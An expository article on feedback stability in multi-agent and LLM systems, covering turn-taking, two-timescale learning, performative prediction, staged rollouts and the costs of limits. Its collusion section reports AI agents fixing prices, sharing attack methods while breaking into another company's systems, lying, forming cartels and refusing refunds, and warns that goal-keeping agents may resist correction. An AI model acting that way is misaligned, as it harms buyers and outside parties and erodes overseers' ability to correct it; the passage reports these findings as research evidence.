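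The reinforcing loop is at its threshold when each round leaves both deviations unchanged. The rules then reduce to x = a·y and y = b·x, so a·b = 1. Since s cancels out, the threshold is a gain of 1 for any step size, whoever moves first. With a gain of 2.25, the deviation grows slightly more per round when the two take turns, because the editor responds to a writer who has already moved further away. At s = 0.3 it grows by 19% per round, compared with 15% per step when both move together.

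### Turns in a larger group

The eleven agents competing for charging slots benefit much more. When they all respond at once, their deviations grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. If they respond one after another, each seeing the latest demand of the other ten, the group is stable without any damping. If every agent starts one unit above normal, total excess demand goes from 11 units to −2.9 after one round and −0.6 after two.

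This works because an agent that moves alone always lowers a quantity shared by all eleven agents or leaves it unchanged. The quantity is half the sum of the squared deviations plus 0.15 times the sum of the products of every pair of deviations, and it cannot fall below zero. When all eleven move together, they can raise it. The writer and the editor in the opposing loop share no such quantity, because one follows while the other resists.

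The drawback is time, since a round now takes eleven turns. Someone also has to enforce the order and decide what happens when an agent misses its turn. The charging network could do both, but agents on the open internet may have no one to do either.

### Turns in two-player games

The mathematics of turn-taking is best developed for zero-sum games, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. Suppose one player chooses x to make the product x·y as large as possible, while the other chooses y to make it as small as possible. Each repeatedly takes a step of size η in the direction that improves its own result:

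x_next = x + η·y

y_next = y − η·x (moving together), or y_next = y − η·x_next (taking turns)

When the players move at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium, x = y = 0, by √(1 + η²), where η is the step size. The distance grows at any positive step size, and with η = 0.5 it grows by about 12% per step.

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that taking turns keeps the players within bounds in this kind of game if η is below 2. For η = 0.5, the quantity 2x² + 2y² + x·y never changes, so the players keep circling the equilibrium on an ellipse without ever reaching it. In the two-agent model, taking turns brought the agents to rest only because each was also drawn back towards its resting point.

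Bailey and colleagues also give a guarantee for a player who controls only its own updates. Its regret, meaning how much better it would have done with the best fixed strategy, stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts and however the opponent behaves. The guarantee extends beyond zero-sum games, provided each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy. It covers only that player's results and doesn't ensure that the group will be stable.

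Many games give each player a preferred position of its own, which pulls it back much as damping does. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove that players in such games reach equilibrium in fewer rounds when they take turns than when they move simultaneously. The number of rounds depends on three numbers. Two describe how unevenly each player's own costs curve, and the third, κ, describes how strongly the players affect each other. If all three are 100, the formula for simultaneous steps gives 10,200 and the one for turns gives at most 2,200, ignoring constant factors. Only the simultaneous formula squares κ, so taking turns helps most when the players affect each other strongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) had shown a similar advantage near the equilibrium in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent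 for Minimax Optimization*.

Lee, Cho and Yun also propose a version in which each player responds to a projection of where the players are heading. This version reaches the equilibrium even in the x·y game, where players taking ordinary turns circle it without reaching it. Each player acts before the other's move is complete, much as the warehouse agent reacts to how fast its stock is changing.

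These results assume that strategies can take any value, but a player choosing between actions has to keep its probabilities between 0 and 1. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that taking turns still helps if the equilibrium gives every action some probability. The error after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T, while the known guarantee for simultaneous steps is 1/√T. At these rates, cutting the error to a hundredth would take about 100 times as many rounds with turns and 10,000 times as many without. This error is measured on the players' average strategies over all rounds, so their current strategies may still be cycling, which matters if each round has real consequences.

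### Sequential policy updates

Agents with a common goal can still undermine one another by learning at the same time. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents that each choose a number and share a reward equal to the product of the two numbers. Each agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, picks numbers at random around an average. The averages start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625, and the limit on policy changes lets each average move by up to 1.

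The first agent's partner is positive, so the first agent does best by moving up to 0.75. The second agent's partner is negative, so the second agent does best by moving down to −0.75. Either move alone would raise the expected reward to 0.1875, but both moves together lower it to −0.5625. If the second agent waits until the first has moved, its partner is now positive, so it moves up to 1.25 and the reward rises to 0.9375.

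Kuba and colleagues turn this into a general method in which agents update one at a time, each taking account of the updates already made in that round. They prove that

new reward ≥ old reward + sum over agents of (estimated gain − C × change in policy)

Each agent picks the policy that maximizes its own bracket. It can always get zero by changing nothing, so no bracket needs to be negative and the team's expected reward never falls. If the update order is random and every order is possible, the team approaches policies that no agent could improve by changing alone. A better solution may still exist that requires several agents to change together.

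The proof assumes that all agents share one reward and can calculate the gains exactly. It also permits only tiny policy changes, because C is so large. If each future reward counts for 1% less per step of delay, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage any action can have over the policy's average. The practical versions of the method therefore replace the penalty with a looser limit on each change, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

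In simulated robots whose limbs were separate agents, these versions beat earlier methods, and the lead grew with the number of agents. In three battles from the video game StarCraft II, every method the researchers compared won 100% of the time. The earlier methods in the robot tests differed in other ways too, such as making all agents share one policy, so the results do not show how much of the lead came from taking turns.

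Later work gives similar guarantees for other arrangements. In *HCPO* (2025), a conductor, which guides the team, updates first, and then the agents update one after another. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that agents learning from a guiding policy improve steadily.

Copies of one model pose a problem for all these methods. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* that when agents share parameters, updating one agent changes the others before their turn. Five LLM agents that run on the same weights therefore cannot take turns at training unless the operator gives each agent its own copy or lets some keep using the old version for a while.

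### Sequential training of language models

*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential updates to teams of three small language models. Each model may change only slightly per round, and each update accounts for the ones before it. The paper guarantees improvement only when the expected gain exceeds the penalties for the size of these changes and for errors in estimating the gains.

They also claim that an operator can replace any member with a stronger model without retraining the rest. The guarantee covers a lower bound on performance, and actual scores both rose and fell. Replacing two of the three 4-billion-parameter models with 8-billion-parameter models from the same family raised the average score on three reasoning tests by 10.4 points. Replacing one with an 8-billion-parameter model from another family lowered it by 0.6 points. That model may have been weaker at these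 tests despite its size, but an operator who judged strength by size alone would have lowered the team's average score.

Xie, Xu and colleagues did not train the same teams with simultaneous updates for comparison, so their experiments cannot show how much the sequence contributed.

The order of updates may matter as well. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, train a single LLM agent by treating each turn of a long task as a separate virtual agent. They update the last turn first and work backwards, so each turn learns to prepare for later turns that have already improved. They prove that this order reaches the best possible policy in a simplified setting, and report that it also worked best in their tests. Kuba and colleagues needed a random order for their result about where the team ends up, so an order that is good in one setting may be poor in another. Virtual agents that belong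 to one model and share its goal are also easier to coordinate than agents with different owners.

There seems to be no published experiment that varies only whether separate LLM agents in a feedback loop adapt together or in turn. The case for having such agents adapt in turn therefore rests on mathematics and on evidence from simpler learning programs.

### Adapting at different speeds

Having agents adapt at different speeds requires only one agent to slow down, whereas taking turns requires a schedule that everyone follows. Suppose the writer in the opposing loop moves all the way to its preferred response at every step, while the editor moves only a tenth of the way. The deviation shrinks by about 53% per step even though both move at once, compared with only 9% if both moved a tenth of the way. The fast agent tracks the slow one closely, so the slow agent sees an almost up-to-date response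 to its own position.

In the limit, the writer settles completely before each move by the editor. Then x = a·y, and the editor's rule becomes

y_next = (1 − s·(1 − a·b))·y

With a gain of −2.25, the deviation shrinks for any s below about 0.615. If the gain is +2.25, the bracket becomes 1 + 1.25·s, so the deviation grows at any speed. Having agents adapt at different speeds, like having them take turns, therefore does not stabilize a reinforcing loop with a gain above 1.

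Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, gives the standard theory for learners that work from noisy data. Under some technical conditions, both learners converge if the slow learner's steps become vanishingly small compared with the fast learner's, the fast learner settles whenever the slow one holds still, and the slow one settles when the fast one always responds fully. The approach is attractive mainly because it replaces one hard problem with two easier ones. In a group, however, the fast learner can be a team of agents in an unstable loop of their own, in which case the slow learner never gets a settled response.

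LLM agents adapt quickly through their context and slowly through their weights. A developer could use this difference by retraining agents only after their behaviour has stopped changing. Borkar's conditions would not strictly apply, since real update schedules have fixed speeds and agents may never settle completely.

### Models that change the data they learn from

Retraining can create a feedback loop even with one model. Suppose an agent predicts how many minutes a job will take. Workers treat the prediction as a deadline and tend to fill the time they are given, so a job takes 10 minutes plus half the predicted time. If the first prediction is 10, retraining on the latest results gives 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, approaching 20. If jobs instead took 10 minutes plus 1.2 times the prediction, retraining would give 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and the predictions would grow without limit.

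Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Performative Prediction*. Their convergence condition uses three numbers:

- **ε** is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- **β** is how sharply the slope of the training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, can change as the data or the model changes.
- **c** is the least curvature of the loss, which determines how firmly the data pin down the best model.

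Repeated retraining converges if ε·β/c is below 1 and can fail to converge if it is above 1. When it is below 1, each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most ε·β/c, which acts as a bound on the loop gain. In the deadline example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and c are both 1, so the condition is that ε is below 1.

Convergence means that the model is the best one for the data it produces. When the agent predicts 20 minutes, it is perfectly accurate, but jobs take twice as long as they would without a prediction, and accuracy tests would not reveal this harm. The condition is also hard to apply to LLMs, because the loss of a large neural network generally lacks the minimum curvature that the theorem requires.

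Several learners can each meet their own condition for convergence even though the group does not converge. Suppose two agents predict the same jobs, and a job takes 10 minutes plus 0.6 times each agent's prediction. If one prediction stays fixed, retraining the other converges, because its gain is 0.6. If both retrain, the gain is 1.2 and the predictions grow without limit. Taking turns does not help, because if each agent retrains until it settles while the other waits, it responds to the other with a strength of 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5, which gives the loop gain of 2.25 in the two-agent model.

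Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* that repeated retraining converges for several learners when their effects on one another's data are weak enough. Piliouras and Yu (2022) show in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that learners predicting the same outcome can settle if they update cautiously, but can become chaotic if they do not.

### How fast an agent may change itself

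An agent can also destabilise a system by changing its strategy too quickly. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study one agent that controls a physical system, gradually adapts its settings and sometimes switches to a different controller. Each controller keeps the system stable on its own, but a switch can leave the system further from rest by the new controller's measure. If switches are frequent, these increases can add up faster than the system recovers.

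Let d be the rate at which disturbances die out while the settings stay fixed. Adaptation at a speed r uses up L·r of that rate, and a delay of T uses up B·T, where L and B measure how sensitive the system is to each. If a switch can multiply the disturbance measure by at most m, the system is stable when

average time between switches > ln(m) / (d − L·r − B·T)

as long as the denominator is positive. In Eslami and Yu's simulated example, d = 0.609, L = 0.8, B = 2.5 and m = 2.2.

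| Adaptation speed r | Delay (seconds) | Required average time between switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 seconds |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.9 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.8 seconds |
| 0.77 or more | Any | No time is long enough |

Faster learning and slower reasoning therefore both require less frequent switching. Eslami and Yu describe these as drawing on a shared "stability budget", along with changes to the agent's goals and to how its components are connected.

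An agent can enforce a minimum time between switches by changing controllers only when the evidence clearly favours the other one, which works like a deadband on changes of strategy. If the score that compares the controllers must move from +h to −h before a switch, and it can change by at most M per second, switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart.

Eslami and Yu state that their full condition is sufficient but conservative, so a system that fails it may still be stable. Their simulations test the combined condition at two widely separated points, which reveals little about cases near the boundary. A system that switched every 4 seconds and adapted slowly came to rest, while one that switched every 0.4 seconds and adapted 23 times as fast did not. For switching alone, they report the observed boundary as about 1.2 seconds in one part of the paper and 1.35 in another. If the higher figure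 is right, the calculated limit of 1.3 seconds was slightly too low to guarantee stability, and the constants may need a safety margin.

The model contains only one agent, and bounding L or B for an LLM would be hard. In a group, different owners may control the delays, learning speeds and switching rules, so no single agent can check the budget. Eslami and Yu suggest a supervisor or an agreed division of the budget, but leave the multi-agent version to future work.

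### Releasing a new version to part of the group

A partial release limits how many agents a bad update reaches, and the agents that keep the old version provide a comparison group. How well it contains harm depends on which agents get the update first. In a star network, errors that start at the central agent spread furthest, so an operator would do better to start with outer agents. Restoring the old version may not undo the damage if the new one has already written to memories that the old one will read.

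Mixing versions can create problems that neither version has alone. Suppose the old writer and editor have response strengths of 1.5 and 0.6, and the new ones have 0.6 and 1.5. Each pair has a loop gain of 0.9.

| Writer | Editor | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.9 |
| New | New | 0.9 |
| Old | New | 2.25 |
| New | Old | 0.36 |

The loop runs away during the changeover if the operator updates the editor first, but stays stable throughout if the operator updates the writer first. Testing only the old system and the finished new one would not reveal this, so a test has to include every mixture of old and updated agents that will occur during the changeover.

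A small trial can also miss a problem that appears only when most agents have changed. Suppose eleven agents competing for charging slots start with a cautious version that lowers an agent's demand by 0.05 units for every unit of excess from another agent. A new version lowers it by 0.15 units. The table shows the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks at each step if all eleven agents respond at once.

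| Agents with the new version | Growth factor per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 1.02 |
| 11 | 1.50 |

A trial with one or two agents would look safe because disturbances still die out, but the group becomes unstable when the sixth agent changes. An operator who checked only whether the group settled would get no warning. Measuring how quickly it settled would show the factor rising by about 0.08 with each new agent, a trend that predicts instability at six or seven agents. The trend might be less regular in a real system, which is a reason to expand the release in small steps and measure again after each one.

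Comparing the updated agents with those still on the old version can also be misleading. Both groups share the same charging slots, so the update will also make agents on the old version do better or worse, and the difference between the groups will understate the update's effect.

For LLM agents, the closest evidence on mixed versions comes from Xie, Xu and colleagues, who found that a team's scores often fell when it combined models that reason at length with models that do not. They measured success on reasoning and planning tests, not whether disturbances grew. No one appears to have published a test that raises the share of updated LLM agents in a group step by step to look for a threshold.

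## What limiting feedback costs the group

A group of agents can be stable and still do its job badly, so judging a limit on feedback requires measuring how well the whole group performs. This includes the average result, the worst cases, how quickly the group responds to real changes, how well it uses facts that only some agents know, and how it divides gains and losses among its members.

A limit can improve one measure of the group's performance and worsen others. Suppose two shops' purchasing agents order from the same warehouse, and the operator caps each agent at 100 units a week. If one agent mistakenly orders 1,000 units, the cap stops it from emptying the warehouse, so the worst case improves. But if the other shop needs 300 units for a local festival, its agent has to spread the order over three weeks. The group responds more slowly, and the shop with the festival bears the whole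 loss. The cap also hides the full order from the warehouse, which had no other sign that a festival was coming. The average result for both shops over a whole year might hardly change.

### Does lower gain always cost performance?

The argument that limiting feedback makes the group do worse has three premises: without a limit, the agents respond in the way that is best for the group; the limit changes their response; and any other response is worse for the group.

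The second premise fails when the agents never reach the cap. The third holds only once someone has decided how much weight to give each part of collective performance. But the first premise is the weakest, as a simple model of a warehouse shows.

Let g be the gap between the target stock and the actual stock at the start of a week. An agent orders the average weekly demand plus k times the gap, and the goods arrive that week. Demand differs from its average by a random amount d, with variance σ²:

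g_next = (1 − k)·g + d

In the long run the variance of the gap, V, stays the same from week to week, so V = (1 − k)²·V + σ². Solving this for k between 0 and 2 gives

Var(stock) = σ² / (k·(2 − k))

Var(orders) = k²·Var(stock) = k·σ² / (2 − k)

The table shows both as multiples of the variance of demand.

| k | Variance of stock | Variance of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.78 | 9.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
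| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 0.11 |

An agent with k above 1 overreacts, and lowering k to 1 makes both stock and orders steadier. The argument is right only below 1, where lowering k further makes orders steadier but the stock less steady.

Agents that are each tuned to work well alone can still overreact as a group. If two agents restock the same warehouse and each orders the full gap, their combined k is 2 and the variance grows without limit. If each orders half the gap, their combined k is 1, which is the best value for the stock. But in a test of either agent alone, ordering half the gap would give worse results than ordering all of it.

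LLM agents seem to overreact in supply chains. Budget caps reduced both the cost and the run-to-run variation of Long and colleagues' Beer Game agents. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) varied how cautious the agents were in a similar game. Agents that over-ordered to avoid running out amplified swings in demand the most, and agents that balanced the cost of holding stock against the cost of running out amplified them the least. Agents that kept very little stock fell in between, because they ran out and then ordered in bursts. Limiting agents too much could therefore also make orders less steady.

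The right amount of damping may also change with conditions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave LLMs the tasks from nine management experiments on people, and the models largely reproduced the human results. One experiment concerned forecasters' tendency to overreact to errors in stable conditions and underreact in unstable ones. If LLM agents share this tendency, damping that helps when demand is stable would do harm when demand is shifting. The study used old models such as GPT-4, so current agents may behave differently.

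### Steadier orders, more variable stock

In the warehouse model, lowering k below 1 makes orders vary less but stock vary more, a trade-off that supply-chain managers know as order smoothing. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and lowers k from 1 to 0.2. The standard deviation of its orders falls from 20 to 6.7, while that of its stock rises from 20 to 33.3.

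If the supplier keeps enough capacity for orders two standard deviations above average, it now needs capacity for 113 units a week instead of 140. If the shop keeps a safety stock of two standard deviations, it now needs 67 units instead of 40. At the Beer Game's storage cost of $0.50 per unit per week, the 27 extra units cost the shop about $13 a week. The supplier needs 27 fewer units of capacity, so smoothing benefits the pair if a unit of spare capacity costs the supplier more than $0.50 a week. But the shop has no reason to agree unless the supplier shares the saving.

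Smoothing also slows the response to lasting changes. If average demand rises by 10 units and the agent's forecast does not change, the stock settles 10/k units below target, which is 10 units at k = 1 and 50 units at k = 0.2.

Smoothing raises the variability of the stock by a smaller percentage when deliveries are slow. If the agent counts the goods on the way, each extra week of delivery time adds σ² to the variance of the stock, whatever k is. Lowering k from 1 to 0.2 therefore raises the standard deviation of the stock by 67% when goods arrive the same week, but by only 16% when delivery takes four weeks longer.

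These formulas are for demand that is independent from week to week. When high demand tends to persist, even the perfectly rational company that Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang describe places orders that vary more than its sales, and forcing its bullwhip ratio down to 1 would raise its costs.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

Control theory has a more general trade-off, which Hendrik Bode discovered. Let S(ω) be the factor by which a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. In a system that moves in steps, ω runs from 0, for a push that never changes, to π, for a push that reverses at every step. Under certain conditions,

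∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken from ω = 0 to ω = π

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the loop shrinks disturbances and positive where it enlarges them, so the reductions and increases must balance. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) quotes the engineer Gunter Stein, who compared it to a conservation law for "sensitivity dirt".

The integral is zero if the loop is linear, doesn't change over time, responds at least one step late, and is stable both with and without the feedback. If the system would be unstable without feedback, the integral is above zero, so amplification outweighs suppression.

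The opposing loop between the writer and the editor meets these conditions when its gain is between −1 and 0. If the gain is G, then

|S(ω)| = 1 / |1 − G·e^(−2iω)|

The table shows how far three kinds of outside push, each of size 1, move the draft.

| Loop gain G | Lasting push | Push that reverses every two steps | Variance from random pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.53 | 10 | 5.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.3 |
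| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a gain of −0.9, the editor's objections nearly halve the effect of a publisher's constant demand for longer drafts. If the publisher reverses its demand every two steps, each objection arrives just after a reversal and reinforces the new demand instead of opposing it. The objections amplify disturbances that repeat every three to six steps and reduce slower and faster ones.

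Lowering the gain therefore worsens the group's performance if most disturbances last a long time, and improves it if they are random or repeat at a frequency that the feedback amplifies. A designer needs to know which disturbances are common before deciding how strongly the agents should respond.

The trade-off has exceptions. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) points out that the standard formula covers only one mathematical class of loops, and studies how a design with time delays can avoid the trade-off. LLM agents are not linear, so the formula need not hold exactly for them either. It also applies only to feedback. When Long and colleagues told every company the current customer demand, agents could respond to a change before it showed up as an error in their own stock.

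### How coordination affects results

The broadest evidence on the costs and benefits of links between LLM agents comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. The researchers kept prompts and tools the same throughout and gave the single agent extra rounds of reasoning to match the teams' computing budget.

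| Design | How it works | Turns per task | Tasks failed | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 53.4% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Three agents work without contact, and software joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 63.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks the results | 27.7 | 53.7% | 4.4 |
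| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 | 52.3% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other | 44.3 | 54.8% | 5.1 |

The last column has attracted the most attention and is easy to misread. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of an earlier version of the paper, describes it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The paper now defines it as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs.

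It is unclear what the factor of 17.2 measures, since the paper that reports it records no coordination failures among independent agents. It cannot mean that independent teams failed 17.2 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The failure rates in the table give a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if n agents make independent errors, the chance that at least one spoils the result is at most n times a single agent's chance of failure, which limits the factor to three for these three-agent teams.

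Agents without contact have no loop between them, so the factor isn't a loop gain either. Independent teams did worse because nothing checked their answers. Their rate of factual errors was 4.6% higher than a single agent's, while teams with checks or debate reduced the rate by an average of 22.7%. Cutting every link between agents prevents runaway feedback, but it also removes the opposing loops that correct mistakes.

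How much coordination helped depended heavily on the task. The table shows the change in the average success rate relative to a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
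| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations. Crafting has to happen in order, and a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9%) and office work (+6%).

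Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated from it that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In 15 of 16 new cases, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent, though each case had only 20 tasks. They calculated the threshold from the interaction between single-agent success and team size, which is not statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same task set.

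The statistical model explained 51% of the variation in results across four sets of tasks, and 37% after the researchers added two more. It wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best for each of three newer models. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

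### What later tests found

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer service, in about 7,950 conversations with a simulated customer. In their centralised team, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and about equally well in the other. In two of these comparisons, the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time, so under the rule, a team should have helped, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

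However, a flaw in the team's design kept the agent that planned database changes from seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and only a quarter of its orders went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the main experiment with it. Their results are therefore good evidence that dividing work can have significant drawbacks, but weaker evidence against the 45% rule.

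Many reports of gains from teamwork compare a team that calls the model many times with one agent that calls it once, so the gains may come from the extra calls. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies for this problem. The team had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them it did no better than a single agent that answered several times and took a vote. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lowered accuracy.

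Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how this can happen. In each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability u and a right agent becomes wrong with probability v. The share of right agents then moves towards

p* = u / (u + v)

With u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, p* is 67%. A group that starts at 50% improves with discussion, while one that starts at 80% falls to 76% after one round and keeps falling. Limiting the number of rounds would make the second group both more stable and more accurate. This is also one reason coordination might stop helping once agents are good enough alone.

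Agents can gain information by communicating only if they know different things, and they still have to use what they are told. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with evidence scattered among the agents, debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options.

Other tests show large gains from feedback at similar cost. *AgentRadio* (2026) describes four Claude Opus 4.6 agents that stay aware of each other's progress during long tasks. They succeeded 62.1% of the time at $19.45 per task, while the best of six independent attempts succeeded 37.9% of the time at $17.76. The team also beat a single agent running the newer Opus 4.8, which succeeded 57.2% of the time. Cutting the links between agents would make them much less successful at work like this.

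The best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*. Adding agents can also waste effort even when total output rises. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks when the group doubled from 10 agents to 20, but the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro's group fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.

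None of these experiments added a limit to a team and measured both its stability and its results. They show how much the links between agents contribute to results on different tasks, and therefore how much an operator can lose by weakening them.

### The five kinds of limit compared

The table assumes that someone applies each limit alone.

| Limit | Loops it can stabilise | What the designer needs to know | Main cost | Who usually bears it |
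|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping | Opposing loops. It only slows reinforcing loops with a gain above 1 | The sign and rough size of the gain | Slow response to real changes | Whoever depends on a quick response |
| Caps | None near the resting point, but it bounds both kinds | The largest legitimate action and the smallest harmful one | Blocks rare large actions that are needed | The agent with an exceptional need |
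| Rate limits and dwell times | Opposing loops that overshoot because of old data | The longest likely loop delay | Problems continue until the next permitted action | Agents with urgent requests |
| Decoupling | Both kinds, if it brings the gain between −1 and 1 | Every link, including hidden ones | Lost information and lost correction | Agents that rely on what others know |
| Staged updates | Many opposing loops, often with some damping. It cannot stop reinforcing loops with a gain above 1 | Everything that adapts, and in what order | Slower learning | Agents waiting for their turn |

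An operator can reduce some of these drawbacks without loosening the limit. The loop delay determined AURA's 8-second dwell time, and most of that delay was the 5 seconds between the agents' decisions. If the agents decided every second, the delay would fall from the 7 seconds that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang estimated to about 3 seconds, and a 4-second dwell time would be enough.

### Who gains and who loses

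Limits on a shared resource often come with a priority rule, which can protect one agent by leaving less for another. Suppose two agents, A and B, share 100 hours of computing time, and A needs 80 hours while B needs 50.

| Rule | A receives | B receives | A's shortfall | B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has priority | 80 | 20 | 0% | 60% |
| In proportion to need | 61.5 | 38.5 | 23% | 23% |

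The total shortfall is 30 hours under both rules, so a measure of the group's total would not distinguish them. The priority rule also passes A's fluctuations on to B. If A's needs vary between 40 and 80 hours, A always gets what it needs, while B's share varies between 50 and 20 hours.

Giving A priority can still be right if, for example, A dispatches ambulances and B writes marketing copy, because an hour lost by A does far more harm. The case is weaker when A has priority only because its owner set up the rule or pays more. A guaranteed minimum for B would limit how much it can lose, and rotating priority would spread the losses when the agents' needs are equally important.

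A rule meant to protect one agent may benefit another instead. AURA prioritised promised levels of service, yet the protected service missed its latency target more often, while the other service almost always met its own. An operator therefore needs to measure each agent's results as well as the group's.

### Cooperation and collusion

Limiting feedback can also harm people outside the group. When Anthropic's selling agents agreed on minimum prices, they cooperated successfully at the buyers' expense. Prices that sellers fix can be very steady, so stability is no evidence that a market is working well. If a group's actions affect outsiders, any measure of collective performance has to include those effects.

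More contact between agents makes both useful cooperation and collusion easier. Anderson describes how OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents shared attack methods on their message board in the shared package store while breaking into another company's systems. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse such work. The agents that found the board may also have already been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the contact changed their behaviour.

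Cutting links would make such collusion harder, but it would also remove the gains that teams like AgentRadio's achieve. Training is another possible remedy, but it involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents. Training them to resist manipulation can have the opposite effect. In a simulated business competition, Claude agents lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson warns that agents trained to keep their own goals may also become harder for people to correct.

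## How to test whether a limit works

A group may settle after an operator adds a limit because the disturbance ended by itself, or because the limit stopped the agents from doing anything at all. A good test therefore runs several versions of the same system against the same disturbances and measures collective performance as well as stability.

### Isolating the interaction

| Version of the system | What it helps to rule out |
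|---|---|
| No agents, fixed settings | The surroundings cause the swings |
| Each agent alone, the others' settings fixed | One agent causes the swings without the others |
| All agents, no limit | There was no problem to fix |
| All agents, full limit | The limit has no effect |
| All agents, one part of the limit switched off | That part contributes nothing |
| All agents, limit at several strengths | The result depends on one lucky setting |

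Suppose two agents restock a warehouse. The variance of the stock is 4 with no agents, 6 with the first agent alone and 7 with the second alone. If the agents added variation independently, the variance with both would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it is 30 instead, the extra 21 comes from the agents' effects on each other. A limit that brings the variance down to 12 has removed most of that extra variance. This calculation isn't possible for the AURA experiment, which ran only one of its two agents alone.

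The extra variation could still come from a one-way influence instead of a loop. A tester can check by recording one agent's messages and playing them back to the other. In the two-agent model, if the writer starts one unit above normal but receives the editor's requests from an undisturbed run, the deviation disappears after one step, whereas a live editor would send it back 2.25 times as large. Playback works best for small disturbances, because recorded replies soon stop making sense if the writer does something new.

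Another control applies the same amount of interference at random. If an arbiter steadies a group by rejecting 100 proposals, a second arbiter could reject 100 random ones. If both work equally well, the first arbiter's rules for choosing proposals add nothing. *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control in a simulated market, keeping the strength of every intervention the same and changing only its timing.

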